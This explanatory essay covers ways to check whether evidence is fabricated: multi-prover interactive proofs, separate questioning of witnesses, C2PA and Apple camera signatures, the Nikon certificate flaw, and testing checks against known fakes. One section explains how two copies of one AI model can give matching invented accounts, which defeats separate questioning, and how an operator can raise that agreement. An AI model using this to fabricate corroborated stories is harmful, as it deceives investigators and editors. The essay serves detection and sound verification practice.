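A fabricator who has learned to avoid contradictions can pass any check that tests only for contradictions. Whether other checks work depends on what the fabricator can foresee or control. An investigator can question two sources separately, and a camera can sign a photograph as it takes it. Both methods can fail, so anyone who relies on a check needs to measure how often fakes pass it.

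### Two provers who cannot confer

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much a weak checker can learn from powerful but untrustworthy witnesses. In an interactive proof, a program with limited time, called the verifier, questions a prover, which has unlimited computing power and may give any answer that helps make a claim look true. MIP* = RE (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a quantum version of these proofs, gives a simple example with two provers. The example is about networks, but it applies equally well to a party.

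Suppose a host wants to divide the guests between two rooms so that people who have quarrelled are apart. Every guest has quarrelled with the same number of others. The host knows that either some division separates at least 90% of the quarrelling pairs, or no division separates more than 60%. Two provers insist that a 90% division exists. They can agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate during the questioning, which goes like this:

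1. The host picks a quarrelling pair at random, such as Anna and Ben.
2. The host tosses a coin to choose Anna or Ben, and asks the first prover which room that guest is in. The host then tosses again and asks the second prover in the same way.
3. If both questions concerned the same guest, the provers pass by naming the same room. Otherwise they pass by naming different rooms.

If a division separates 90% of the pairs, both provers can answer from it. They always pass when the questions concern the same guest, which happens half the time, and they pass 90% of the other rounds, so they pass 95% overall. If the best division separates only 60% of the pairs, provers who answer from it pass 80% of rounds, and Ji and colleagues prove that provers can't pass more than 90% with any strategy. A prover who hears Ben's name doesn't know whether the other prover is answering about Ben or Anna, so if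 they use two different divisions to separate more pairs, they will sometimes contradict each other about the same guest.

One round is weak evidence, since a true claim is only slightly more likely to pass than a false one. But the host can play 1,000 rounds and require 925 passes. Provers with a real 90% division will almost always succeed, and provers without one will succeed less than 1% of the time.

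The host never needs to see the whole division of guests into rooms. For a million guests, the full list would contain a million room assignments, but a question only has to identify one guest, which takes about 20 binary digits. A guest list a thousand times longer would add only ten digits to each question.

This works only if the provers cannot communicate. If they could compare questions, they would pass every round by naming the same room for the same guest and different rooms for different guests. *Quantum Multi Prover Interactive Proofs with Communicating Provers* (2008) notes that, for a verifier without quantum technology, two provers who can communicate are equivalent to one.

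*Quantum space, ground space traversal, and how to embed multi-prover interactive proofs* (2022) describes another protocol, for puzzles in which each rule involves three yes-or-no values. The verifier picks a rule at random, asks one prover for all three values, and asks the other for one of them. The first prover can easily invent three values that satisfy the rule, but they may contradict the second prover's answer, because the second prover doesn't know which rule the verifier picked.

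Two theorems describe how much the second prover adds. With one prover, the verifier can check exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE, which a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took (IP = PSPACE). With two isolated provers, it can check exactly the problems in NEXP, where a solution may be so long that reading it would take exponential time (MIP = NEXP). NEXP contains PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is much larger. For example, a short program might describe a network with more points than anyone could list. Two provers could still convince a verifier that the points can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) compares the method to "police-style" interrogation, and *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) explains that the verifier gains power by using one prover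 to check the other's answers.

### Copies of one model as witnesses

The comparison with police interviews has a limit, because two people can give perfectly consistent answers about a dinner that never took place. If the provers could answer every possible question about the party without failing, their answers would themselves be a division that separates every quarrelling pair, so the claim would be true. The theorems require the provers to be isolated but not independent, so they can share a complete strategy and could even be two copies of one program.

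Human liars find this harder when they haven't foreseen the questions, as in the restaurant experiment. Suppose two separated liars match on half of the unforeseen questions, and each match is independent of the others. They will match on all of ten questions about 0.1% of the time. If honest witnesses match on 90% of the questions, they will match on all ten about 35% of the time. Ten matches are then about 360 times as likely from honest witnesses as from liars.

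Now suppose the witnesses are two copies of one AI model, and they match on 95% of unforeseen questions about an invented event. They will match on all ten about 60% of the time, more often than the honest witnesses would. The likelihood ratio falls to about 0.6, so ten matches would be weak evidence that the event was invented. The copies can match without communicating because they learned from the same text and calculate their answers in the same way. If an interviewer asks each copy what colour the restaurant's door was, both may choose the same plausible colour. Their operator can make them match more often by giving them the same notes or by reducing the randomness in how they choose words. Using models from two companies would reduce the matching less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes.

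The 95% is an assumption, but an investigator who suspects a particular model can measure the real figure by giving two copies the same short cover story, asking them questions the story doesn't answer, and counting the matches. Questions with one obvious answer would be the least useful. The investigator can also hold back a piece of evidence, as in late-disclosure interviews, because the copies' agreement with each other doesn't help them match evidence neither has seen.

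Separate questioning takes at least two interviews and some preparation. It can't help someone who was alone at the time, or an anonymous source who can't name a colleague without being exposed. Online, the questioner also can't be sure that two accounts come from different people. German intelligence could have sent the same surprise question to two of its agents in Britain, but both copies would have reached B.1.a. A fabricator who expects separate questioning can prepare a more detailed story, secretly put the witnesses in touch, or say that the second witness is unavailable.

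### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Another approach is to protect a file from the moment a device or program creates it. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of digits, called its hash. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single pixel produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash.

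The hash alone doesn't show who made the file, because anyone who alters the file can calculate a new hash. The camera therefore signs the hash with a private key, a secret number that it keeps in protected hardware. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key signed that hash. A certificate, issued by an organisation the checker trusts, records who holds the private key.

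To get a trusted timestamp, the device sends a hash of the file to an outside authority, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the file existed by then. The postmark on Garbo's letter about the convoy likewise proved that the letter existed by the postmarked date, and it helped MI5 deceive the Germans even though it was accurate.

Content Credentials, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), combines these methods. In the specification's example, a camera writes a set of statements about a photograph, such as which camera took it. Two statements are compulsory (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions such as "created" or "edited", and the other ties the record to the picture, normally with a hash. The camera signs the statements together and stores the record in the image file. The signature usually belongs to a company rather than the photographer.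 On a photograph from a Pixel 10 phone, for example, Google shows viewers the name of the company that signed the record and the words "Media captured with a camera".

If someone crops the photograph in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a second signed record that refers to the first. If someone alters the photograph in a program that does not support the standard, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A forger can avoid that failure by deleting the record.

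C2PA credentials show that the record is intact and that its signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA says they do not establish whether the recorded information is "true". A valid signature on a picture of a burning warehouse is therefore good evidence that a certain company's camera took it, but the warehouse might be a film set, or the photographer might have pointed the camera at a screen. If German aerial photographs of the de Havilland works had been signed, the signatures would likewise have been valid, although MI5 had faked the damage.

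### Nikon's revoked certificates

A signature can also identify the wrong camera. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released an update for its Z6III camera with a service meant to increase "the credibility of images". Photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes how he used one camera, without credentials, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" A second camera then combined that picture with a blank exposure and signed the result as its own. An official online verification tool accepted the signed image.

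The hash and the signature had both worked correctly. The camera had signed a picture that its sensor had not captured, and the verification tool could confirm only that the camera had signed it. The picture was harmless, but Videomaker warns that someone could have used the flaw to authenticate an AI-generated image.

Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September, eight days after the launch, and suspended the service, according to an e-mail quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then revoked every certificate issued since the launch, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. That was probably the only safe response, but it also affected photographers who had done nothing wrong. Revoking a certificate works only if the programs that check signatures also check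 for revocations. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites kept accepting the false images.

The problem extends beyond Nikon to Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's programme currently defines. In August, *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026) presented an AI-generated image with valid credentials from the app.

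Apple introduced a different system, Reference Image, on the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. The camera's sensor signs the picture data before the phone's operating system receives it, so the operating system can't substitute another picture first. Apple (2026) explains that the phone also collects a signed timestamp about every 15 minutes. When it takes a photograph, it puts the latest timestamp in the record and then requests another. The photograph must have been taken between the two, so a forger can't make it seem older or newer than it is. Apple says that it can revoke fraudulent images without identifying the photographer, and that outsiders can't tell whether two images came from the same phone. It argues that C2PA's approach is vulnerable at every step of editing and can expose photographers in danger, though Apple is promoting its own product.

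Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomes the design. He works at the human rights group WITNESS and contributed to C2PA's guiding principles, and Apple briefed him before the launch. He points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tests whether the subject was three-dimensional. A fabricator could still build a model or stage the scene, though that would take more work than displaying a picture on a screen.

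### What a missing signature means

By February 2026, C2PA (2026) counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. In July, C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had joined its steering committee. Lynch and Hanna (2025) report in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones add credentials to every photograph taken with the built-in camera app.

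These figures do not show how many of the pictures people see have credentials. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) tested a browser extension that displays credentials and found it mostly useless because so few cameras, programs and websites worked together. Wersényi's *Content Credentials* (2026) still describes only a few devices and applications as available.

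As long as credentials are rare, their absence is almost no evidence of fakery. Suppose that 5% of genuine news photographs have valid credentials, compared with 0.1% of fakes. Finding valid credentials then favours authenticity by a likelihood ratio of 50 to 1, but finding none favours fakery by only about 1.05 to 1. If 95% of genuine photographs had credentials, finding none would favour fakery by about 20 to 1.

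Wider adoption would therefore make signatures more useful, but it would also make honest people without them look dishonest. A family's old photographs have no credentials, and neither do paper records from a country where the archive has burned down. A whistleblower may remove a file's record in case it identifies the device. Newer equipment also costs money. The iPhone 18 Pro starts at $1,199 (Apple, 2026), and users have to switch on its reference mode themselves. At launch, the mode was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take them.

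A fabricator can take advantage of patchy adoption by submitting an unsigned picture and claiming that a messaging app removed the record. An editor can't dismiss that explanation as long as it is true of many genuine pictures. The editor could ask for the original file, but an honest source who fears being identified may refuse.

### Counting how many known fakes pass

Horshack's picture was a known fake, and it passed the official check. People who use a check can test it the same way on a larger scale. Suppose a newspaper has a procedure for judging leaked company reports. Its staff collect 50 reports they know are genuine, make 50 fakes with current AI tools, and give the mixed set to editors who don't know which are which. The editors keep to their usual procedure and deadline, because people who know they are being tested may look harder than they normally would.

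Suppose 45 of the 50 genuine reports pass, and so do 45 of the 50 fakes. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 / 0.90, or 1, so the procedure does not help editors tell genuine reports from fakes.

If none of the 50 fakes passes, their true pass rate may still be above zero. At a rate of 6%, all 50 would fail with probability 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. The true rate is therefore probably below 6%, and the likelihood ratio is probably at least 0.90 / 0.058, or about 15. The table gives the same calculation for other results. Each limit in the third column is the pass rate at which that few fakes or fewer would pass only 5% of the time.

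| Fakes that pass, out of 50 | Best estimate of their pass rate | True rate is probably below | Likelihood ratio is probably at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.8% | 15 |
| 1 | 2% | 9.1% | 10 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 45 | 90% | 96% | 0.9 |

A ratio of 15 is useful but not conclusive. An editor who thought a report had a 10% chance of being genuine should raise that to about 63% after it passes. To show that the ratio is at least 100, the newspaper would need to test about 330 fakes and have none pass. These calculations treat the 90% pass rate for genuine reports as exact. With only 50 genuine reports tested, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, which would lower the ratio of 15 to about 14.

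In a trial, Prolific's tool for detecting AI survey respondents caught all 125 surveys completed by AI. By the same arithmetic, the pass rate for agents like those is probably below 2.4%. That is a good result, but it is weak evidence about agents built differently.

The result holds only for fakes of the kind tested. A procedure that catches invented reports might miss a real report with one altered paragraph, and a new model might make better fakes than the one the newspaper used. The newspaper has to repeat the test when the tools change. Each test takes editors' time and requires genuine reports whose origin the staff have established by some other means. Publishing the procedure in detail also helps forgers prepare.

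Large companies tend to keep tidy records, so a test that uses only their genuine reports may also give a misleading pass rate. If the procedure passes 90% of genuine reports from large companies but rejects half of those from small charities, the newspaper will not notice unless it has included some charities' reports in the test.

A fabricator who can use the check can keep trying until a fake passes. The designer of the one survey agent that Zhang and colleagues never caught was able to do this. The newspaper should therefore have someone who has read the procedure make some of its 50 fakes, with as many attempts as a real forger could make.
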